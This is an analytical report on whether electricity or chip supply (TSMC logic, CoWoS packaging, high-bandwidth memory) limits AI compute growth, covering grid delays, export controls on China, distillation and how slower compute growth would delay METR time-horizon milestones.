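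Many of the real projects will be late. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due that year could face delays, and that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of American projects to take longer than the one or two years developers hope for. Both are describing delays, not cancellations. If a project planned for 18 months takes 30, the power arrives a year late, but the total is still the number of gigawatts announced.

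Local opposition is a growing cause of delay. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Residents have some reason to worry about their bills. The Cornell researchers found that data centres on the four grids studied paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs of their own growth in 2025. Opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

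Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. But a local vote stops only one site, and the developer can still try the next county. The federal moratorium that some members of Congress have proposed would prevent that.

### What developers will pay to avoid waiting

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre. It counts costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus the site's value at the end. An American site is worth about $10 billion in the model, which also calculates how much each setback would reduce that value.

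| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much (on-site power only) | $168 million |

A one-year delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price for the life of the site, so a developer should be willing to pay double for power if that gets the site running a year earlier. The site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or over $2 billion a year, but the delay costs only $543 million because it postpones most of that revenue rather than eliminating it. The model relies mainly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust its broad pattern more than any single figure.

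In a study published in November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power a site at 4,317 locations in the continental United States: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant, and two off-grid designs with solar panels and batteries. One solar design converts the power to alternating current, as ordinary buildings do. The other keeps it as direct current (DC), the form that panels and batteries produce and chips use, and costs 18% less on average.

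Each option had to power 100,000 H100 chips for at least 99% of the hours in a year. Solar took two years to build and gas took about four. The wait for the grid ranged from two and a half to five years, depending on the state. The researchers then added a cost to each option for the time before it was ready, at $2.40 per chip-hour, the market rent for an H100.

The grid was generally cheapest without that charge, but with it, DC solar was cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid at 15%. When the researchers cut the time for gas to three years, solar was cheapest at 55% of locations, gas at 35% and the grid at 9%.

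A rough calculation shows why expensive power can be worth buying. At one site in west Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. For a site that draws 100 megawatts on average, the difference is about $190 million a year, or $2.2 billion in today's money over 25 years at the study's 7% discount rate. But 100,000 chips at $2.40 an hour bring in $2.1 billion a year, so solar pays for itself if it starts the site a little over a year sooner.

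The result assumes that every hour of waiting loses a full hour's rent. That is right if the chips are sitting in a warehouse. But chips usually arrive at the end of construction, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, and a developer that has not bought its chips can spend the money elsewhere. Their estimate of the cost of a year's delay works out to only about 80 cents per chip-hour for a site of this size. At the median location in the solar study, the grid and DC solar cost the same when a chip-hour is worth $1.61. At 80 cents, the grid would be cheaper in most places.

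The grid waits in the study may also be too long, because they come from queues of power plants waiting to connect. On the other hand, Newkirk and colleagues left out the cost of the grid upgrades that a large site may need, and a developer in a close race may value a chip-hour at far more than its rent. The 85% is probably too high for an ordinary data-centre owner but may be about right for a frontier developer. Speed is worth more than cheap electricity over a wide range of assumptions, so developers will try hard to get power without waiting for a grid connection.

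### Ways round the grid

The most common way is to burn gas on site. The best-known case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which started up in 122 days, partly because xAI moved into an existing factory and partly because it didn't wait for a full grid supply. If the value of time scales with the size of the site, each year saved on the first 140 megawatts was worth about $760 million. Colossus now uses roughly 460 megawatts of turbines.

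A company that tried to copy this today would have trouble finding the turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, is sold out through 2028. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, though smaller ones come sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the usual time to get on-site power in the United States at one to two years, much less than the four years in the solar study by Newkirk and colleagues. The difference arises largely because the solar study modelled permanent plants with new turbines and left out the piston engines and rented turbines that developers use to save time. Newkirk and colleagues expect the supply of rented turbines and spare capacity to run out as building continues.

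On-site gas also costs more than grid power. In the solar study, plants of 10 to 20 megawatts produce electricity for 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and larger plants get much closer to the grid price. Operators need spare turbines or batteries in case a unit fails, and pollution can cause legal and political trouble. The method works well for hundreds of megawatts, but contractors have little experience with it at gigawatt scale, and most operators plan to switch to the grid when they can. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be supplying data centres worldwide (Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*). According to Kauf, American developers are working on or have proposed 47 gigawatts, which would still be less than half of Howden's 110.

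A cheaper option is flexible demand, where a data centre is connected early if it accepts interruptions when the grid is under strain. Some utilities offer this because a grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, which leaves it with spare capacity in most other hours. A site with 100,000 chips that shut down for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, would lose $21 million in rent at $2.40 per chip-hour. That is a hundredth of what it would lose by waiting a year for a full connection. The IEA estimates that flexible connections, together with better use of existing lines, could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in grid connection queues worldwide.

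Training is easier to interrupt than customer service, because a developer can save the state of a training run and restart it later, while customers in the middle of a task cannot wait for hours. Batteries or backup generators can supply power during an interruption, at extra cost. Flexibility does not help where a power line is too small for the site on an ordinary day.

Developers can also build elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures average sites with grid power and sites with on-site gas. Within the United States, developers favour Texas, which is one reason its queue has grown so long. Moving abroad adds other risks. In the model, a prolonged war with Iran would delay projects in the Emirates by a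 year, add heavy insurance costs, and move the country from first to sixth of the ten countries compared.

The last way is to spread one training run over several sites, so that no single grid connection has to supply all the power. Each site works on part of the data, then shares its changes to the model with the others. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a site must send 16 trillion bits after every step. That takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second. The delay hardly matters if a step takes 30 seconds, but it more than doubles the time for a one-second step.

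Researchers are still working on ways to exchange less data between sites. In the 2024 forecast of scaling to 2030, spreading a training run across several American regions raised the upper estimate of the power available to it ninefold. But spreading a run out helps only with local shortages. Ten 100-megawatt sites need as much electricity as one gigawatt site, and each has to get its own grid connection.

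### A test for whether power is the limit

Chief executives often say that power is the limit. Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicts that power will limit every future data centre, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. They know their businesses, but they also want faster permits, and Nvidia gains if buyers think efficient chips are the answer. How companies use their chips and money is better evidence than what their executives say.

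| What to check | Power is the binding constraint | Power only raises costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries | Buyers store chips or postpone orders because their sites have no power | Chips start work about as soon after delivery as before |
| Chip prices | New chips get cheaper or easier to buy, while rents for running chips rise | New chips stay scarce when rents rise |
| Finished buildings | They stand without power for much longer than the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes | They start up within a few months |
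| Ways round the grid | Developers wait a year or more although they would pay double for power | Developers pay extra for turbines or batteries and open on time |
| World compute | Growth in working chips falls behind growth in sales | The two grow together |

The second row is the most useful because shortages of chips and power both raise rents but have opposite effects on demand for new chips. Buyers compete for every new chip when chips are short, but when power is short they have nowhere to put more, and chipmakers have stock to sell.

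No single row is enough to show that power is the limit. Chips usually arrive last, so a power shortage may lead buyers to postpone orders, and unused chips may never pile up in a warehouse. One building without power may only mean that a contractor made a mistake. Long waits for power, higher electricity bills and a rush to buy turbines don't count as signs that power is the limit, because all of them can occur while compute grows on schedule.

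In late 2026, the evidence mostly suggests that electricity is raising the cost of AI growth rather than limiting it. Waiting for a grid connection delays particular sites by years, especially in northern Virginia and much of Europe, but the leading developers can get power without the grid for less than the delay would cost them. Chip sales were still growing 2.5-fold a year at the last count, which would be unlikely if buyers couldn't power the chips. This could change before 2029, as turbines stay sold out and voters reject more sites. The first clear sign that electricity had become the limit would be chipmakers with unsold stock while developers were still waiting for power.

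## Finding out whether chips are the limit

In January 2026 an analyst asked the managers of TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) whether a lack of electricity was holding AI back. They answered that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that the main bottleneck was TSMC's own output, according to the Chinese summary in statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so its managers see almost everyone's orders. But they also gain if customers fear a shortage and order early, so their answer is worth checking against other evidence.

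### From wafer to server

TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and prints billions of tiny switches on it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, as eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) notes. TSMC cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. It then mounts the dies on a thin layer of silicon wiring, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. This stage is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then put the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks.

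Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. If installation in a data centre takes another three to six months, a change at the chip factory affects working compute seven to ten months later.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC | 2 to 3 years to build a factory | Short |
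| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work going to Amkor and Intel | 6 to 9 months for machines, 3 years for a new plant to reach full output | Short, though capacity has nearly doubled in a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years, if it needs a new factory | Sold out, with the shortage expected to last through 2027 |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn | Probably months, since it needs no chip-making machines | Few public figures |

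### Logic: TSMC's spending

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a size in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity for its two newest generations. A month later, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

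TSMC's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, according to Longport, an investor news feed. In January 2026 it planned to spend at most $56 billion that year, but by July it had raised this to between $60 billion and $64 billion. TSMC's finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that 70% to 80% of the budget would go to advanced manufacturing and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing and other work. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

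The midpoint of that budget is about 52% above the 2025 figure. The average analyst forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, according to 华尔街见闻, a rise of only 21%, though UBS expects $90 billion. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, so TSMC's spending is growing more slowly than its customers'.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that chipmakers won't build for demand that may never come, because a factory costs too much to leave idle. He says TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and used less than 80% of it. That is surely an exaggeration, since TSMC's operating margin was 60% in the second quarter of 2026, but TSMC does seem cautious. When asked when the new Arizona factories would open, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it depended on the market.

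### Packaging: fast growth that may be slowing

Epoch AI collected analysts' estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity up to 2025. The later figures come from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The growth rates below use the midpoint of each range and assume that TSMC reaches its targets at the end of the year.

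| End of year | Wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | 130,000 (estimate) | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | 200,000 (reported target) | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) | 1.3-fold |

From the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold a year, while the total computing power of the chips sold grew 2.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.34 came from more computing power per packaged wafer. If that factor stays the same, the planned capacity allows the computing power sold to grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028. At those rates, it would double in 11 months in 2027 and 15 months in 2028, compared with nine months now.

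This is a rough projection. TSMC may raise its targets, other companies may package more chips, and a new chip generation can suddenly raise computing power per wafer. The projection could also be too high, since larger packages take longer to make and test. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that bigger chips with more memory are already slowing the hourly output of the packaging machines.

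TSMC may raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, according to an unconfirmed Tom's Hardware report, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Buyers would hardly notice the increase, because packaging was only about 15% of the component cost of an AI chip at the end of 2025, so the full 20% would add about 3% to that cost.

### Memory: the largest cost and probably the tightest stage

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component cost in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Much of the rise is because each chip now has more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the older H200. The four big American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and memory made up about $20 billion of the increase.

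Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its EUV machines. In October the computer maker Dell also predicted a severe memory shortage until 2027. Money alone won't fix this quickly because, as Heim points out, memory makers lack clean-room space, the dust-free halls where they make chips, and the few companies that can build such factories have no free capacity.

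The shortage also affects other buyers, because memory becomes more expensive for them when more of it goes to AI chips. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting the market for consumer devices.

### Telling which stage is the tightest

The share of each stage's output that AI already uses is a good clue. According to Epoch AI, the four big designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but there was almost nobody left to outbid for memory, so only new capacity would help. Outbidding is a temporary solution. If total output stayed the same and AI's share doubled every year, 12% would become 96% in three years. It would take longer in practice because TSMC is adding factories.

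Prices, delivery times and stocks help as well, but each can mislead.

Prices should rise most at the stage where the shortage is worst. Rents for finished chips are a less useful sign of a shortage, because legal changes also affect them. The rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This fall may not mean the shortage was ending, because a new American rule was cutting Chinese customers off from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the owners were looking for American tenants.

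Delivery times are easy to misread because chips and the machines that make them have separate queues. In October, the wait for a new packaging machine was about eight months. That wait limits how much packaging capacity TSMC can add next year, but doesn't affect how much its existing machines produce.

Stock builds up just before the tightest stage. If memory is short, logic dies build up; if packaging is short, both dies and memory do; and if power is short, finished chips do. Stock can also grow without a shortage. TSMC's inventory rose by a week's worth in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it was starting up its 2-nanometre lines.

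On this evidence, chips limited the growth of compute in late 2026 more than electricity did. Memory was probably in shortest supply, followed closely by packaging and the newest logic chips. That ranking is less certain than the shortage, because the most detailed figures on components end in 2025. Chip sales were still rising quickly, but demand for AI was growing faster.

### Why the limit moves

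Suppose the world can package 100 chips a month, make enough memory for 120 and make enough logic for 150. It gets 100 chips. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, output rises only to 120, because memory runs out. If the memory makers then expand by 50%, enough for 180 chips, output stops at 150 for lack of logic, which is only 50% more than at the start.

Something similar has happened since 2024. Packaging was the limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded it, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process. But packaging never became plentiful. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei called it "extremely tight" in July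 2026. A forecast based only on today's worst shortage will therefore overestimate how much chip supply will improve when that shortage ends.

According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC's next 3-nanometre factory, in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Japan should follow in 2028. 华尔街见闻 reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027 and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting older 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and plans to double its yearly output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. New factories take time to reach full output, so most of the relief in the supply of logic chips will come in 2028.

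A new generation of manufacturing takes even longer. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high volume. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next one, called A14, in 2028. A government could therefore learn a lot about the world's capacity to make advanced chips in 2029 from decisions that chipmakers have already made.

### A shortage imposed by law

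The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China has plenty of electricity, so its developers are a fairly clear example of how a lack of chips alone affects AI development.

Chinese AI developers most lack advanced Nvidia chips that they can legally import. Chinese companies such as Huawei make their own AI chips, but these also need high-bandwidth memory, much of which China used to buy abroad. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American export controls then effectively closed that market, which also left more memory for American chip designers.

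Chinese developers could get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to a report cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). In Malaysia, the company Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba.

Under a US Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the site gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. With 750 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of recent frontier runs, would take more than ten years. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the developer gets perhaps 40% of that, as developers typically do in a long run. A developer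 might try to spread its work over many small sites, but it would have to connect them well enough to train one model.

People familiar with the companies told Reuters that the rule may delay new models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute. The rule could push back Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

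But GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect. One of the insiders blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Nobody can yet say how much of the delay comes from a lack of chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that, since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by about four months. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so the comparison is a fair guide to China's position, though it includes open models from other countries and leaves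 out closed Chinese models.

In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the new restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, so comparing it with Epoch AI's figure of four months does not show that the gap has already more than doubled.

A company's average lag behind the frontier also depends on how often it releases models. For example, a company's new models might always be three months behind on release day. If it releases one every six months, its best model is between three and nine months behind, or six on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the range is three to 15 months and the average is nine. To compare two reports of the lag, a reader has to know whether each one measures it on release day or averages it over time.

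Any single figure also doesn't show where the capability comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The distinction matters most if American developers slow down, because a company that mostly copies them would slow down too, while one that mostly does its own research could catch up.

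Distillation is the best documented of these. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to a company short of compute because the American model generates a hard answer once and the Chinese team can reuse it many times.

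Distillation doesn't copy everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs chips to train and run its own model. An American official said that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, giving as much credit to better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic agrees with Washington, but it competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls.

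The next year should help settle the dispute. If the defences against distillation hold and the gap stays near four months, Chinese developers' own work probably explains most of their progress. If the gap widens, the cause will be harder to identify, because the defences and the new chip rule arrived at almost the same time.

### Whether the shortage led to more risk assessment

Chinese developers have been short of chips for years, but there is little public evidence that they used any extra time this gave them for safety testing. Their known responses are mostly ways to keep developing models despite the shortage. They rented chips abroad. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began to distil models from Google and Meta instead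 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

This is weak evidence against extra testing, since reporters who write about chips rarely ask about safety. A better test would compare how long each developer spends on risk assessment between finishing a model and releasing it, before and after a shortage begins. The November rule is too recent for that comparison.

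Even so, a chip shortage will probably do little to help risk assessment. A shortage of training chips delays the model itself, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Z.ai can prepare tests for GLM-5.5 while it waits, but cannot run them on the finished model. Testing also takes chips that a developer could use to catch up, and a company that is months behind has a strong incentive to release quickly.

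The shortage may even make some risks harder to control, because it gives developers a reason to put selected skills into small, cheap models that more people can afford to run.

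## Turning slower compute growth into later capabilities

TSMC's packaging plans suggest that compute will grow more slowly in 2027 and 2028. Calculating the resulting delay in capabilities requires a measure of capability that has grown steadily enough to extrapolate, and an estimate of how much of that growth came from compute. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. The most explicit estimate comes from equations that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025.

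### What the time horizon measures

METR gives the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people, mostly specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long the people take. For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success.

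A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, so its odds on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR hires start with no knowledge of the project, so a one-month task is a month's work for a freelancer or a new employee, and less for someone who already knows the code.

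From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

These figures come from different sets of tasks. METR's older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 27-hour estimate comes from new, harder tasks. An earlier change of tasks made little difference to the estimates. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January, the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

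The doubling time is more reliable than METR's time horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but it may come from only a few attempts, and METR had to estimate it for some tasks because nobody completed them. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for these errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

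### From compute to time horizon

The equations use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon at 50% success |
| C | Compute used for training, in FLOP |
| E | Compute used for experiments, in FLOP |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, the number by which better methods multiply training compute |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |
| λ | How strongly extra experiments speed up discovery |
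| ε | Percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute |

In the first equation, a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, A × C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods twice as efficient counts the same as a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods.

The second equation describes research, and economists use the same form for research in general:

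dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and ∝ means "is proportional to". More experiments raise that speed. Because β is positive, each percentage gain takes more experiments than the last.

The rest is easier to follow with growth counted in doublings a year, so that fourfold growth is two doublings. The first equation then becomes:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of A + growth of C)

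Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If compute for experiments grows faster than ideas get harder, progress speeds up, but faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The two effects balance when E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which gives:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The balance returns within months of a change, because compute is growing so fast. If developers also keep splitting their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the result is:

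growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

If ε is constant, everything before the last term is a fixed number, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because R&D compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. If ε had been falling, steady growth in compute would have produced slower and slower growth in time horizons.

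The paper estimates ε at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If R&D compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.9 times a year (2 × 0.95) and effective compute doubles 3.9 times (2 + 1.9). Multiplying 3.9 by ε gives 1.77 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven months that METR measured up to 2025.

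### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that meet this condition fairly well. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families.

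The Llama models were tested on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually tests models. The researchers estimated time horizons for the Qwen models from scores on other benchmarks. Together, these gave 30 data points. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906).

The line flattens for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. The ratio of text to model size has probably stayed closer to constant among the models in METR's record. When the researchers counted only the compute that an ideally trained model would have needed to predict text equally well, the R² rose to 0.949.

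This is decent evidence for the first equation, since the line holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But it covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The second equation, which says that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, is more disputed, and the test can't support it because methods barely varied within each family. The theory implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to other estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

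### The forecast from OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues then estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used the company's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On those projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

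The slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because the tasks AI can complete at that level are shorter, so more of the progress toward one-month tasks would have to come after compute growth slows. Longer tasks would be delayed more for the same reason.

The appendices test two of the assumptions. One test assumes that research depends on staff as well as compute, and that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The other test lets ε fall as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R² of 0.972). One-week tasks at 50% reliability then arrive seven years late instead of two. If returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecast understates the delay.

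### A worked delay for one-month tasks

The 2029 date already looks too late. METR's November figures allow a new calculation, using a working month of 167 hours:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Public models can now complete 27-hour tasks at 50% success. One-month tasks are 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach them in about 9.5 months, in September 2027. If compute growth halved now, each doubling would take 7.2 months, and models would reach one-month tasks in about 19 months, in June 2028, a delay of 9.5 months.

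"Half the growth" means twofold growth a year instead of fourfold, because two doublings a year become one. Halving the percentage instead, from 300% to 150%, wrongly gives 2.5-fold growth and only about half the delay. The table assumes that a developer's R&D compute now grows fourfold a year and that 3.6 months is the doubling time that goes with that growth.

| Growth in R&D compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Wait for one-month tasks | Delay |
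|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | None |
| 3-fold | 4.5 months | 11.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 14.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 2-fold | 7.2 months | 18.9 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.7-fold | 9.4 months | 24.7 months | 15.3 months |

Worldwide chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. TSMC's packaging plans for 2028 would allow growth of about 1.7-fold a year, though the leading developers can increase their compute faster than that for a while.

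These delays are probably overestimates for a milestone so close. The equations assume that progress adjusts at once, but algorithmic progress takes months to respond to a change in compute, and developers take further months to turn compute into a finished model. A shortage that begins today would have much of its effect after September 2027.

The delay also depends on the current time horizon, which is uncertain. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer than METR's figure, or 62 hours, one-month tasks are only 1.4 doublings away, and halving compute growth delays them by five months. If it is 2.3 times shorter, or about 12 hours, they are 3.8 doublings away and the delay is 14 months.

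A slowdown also has to start before models reach a capability in order to delay it. If compute growth halved in January 2028, roughly when growth slows in OpenAI's projections, it would not delay one-month tasks at 50% success, because on the present trend public models would have reached them four months earlier. Tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours are 6.2 doublings away, so the same trend would reach them in about October 2028. Public models would complete 3.7 of those doublings before the slowdown. The remaining 2.5 would take 18 months instead of nine, so year-long tasks would arrive in mid-2029, nine months late.

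AI may take much longer to handle real work than these benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's present rate. Halving compute growth would add another 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would lengthen both delays. The benchmark dates are therefore a better guide to risks from self-contained tasks with a checkable result, such as breaking into a computer system, than to risks from AI that can run a long research project.

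### Whether compute explains the faster pace

The time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, so it is growing 1.9 times as fast. We can use this change to test the equations on events after 2025. If ε and λ/β stayed the same, R&D compute should also be growing 1.9 times as fast, or about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold.

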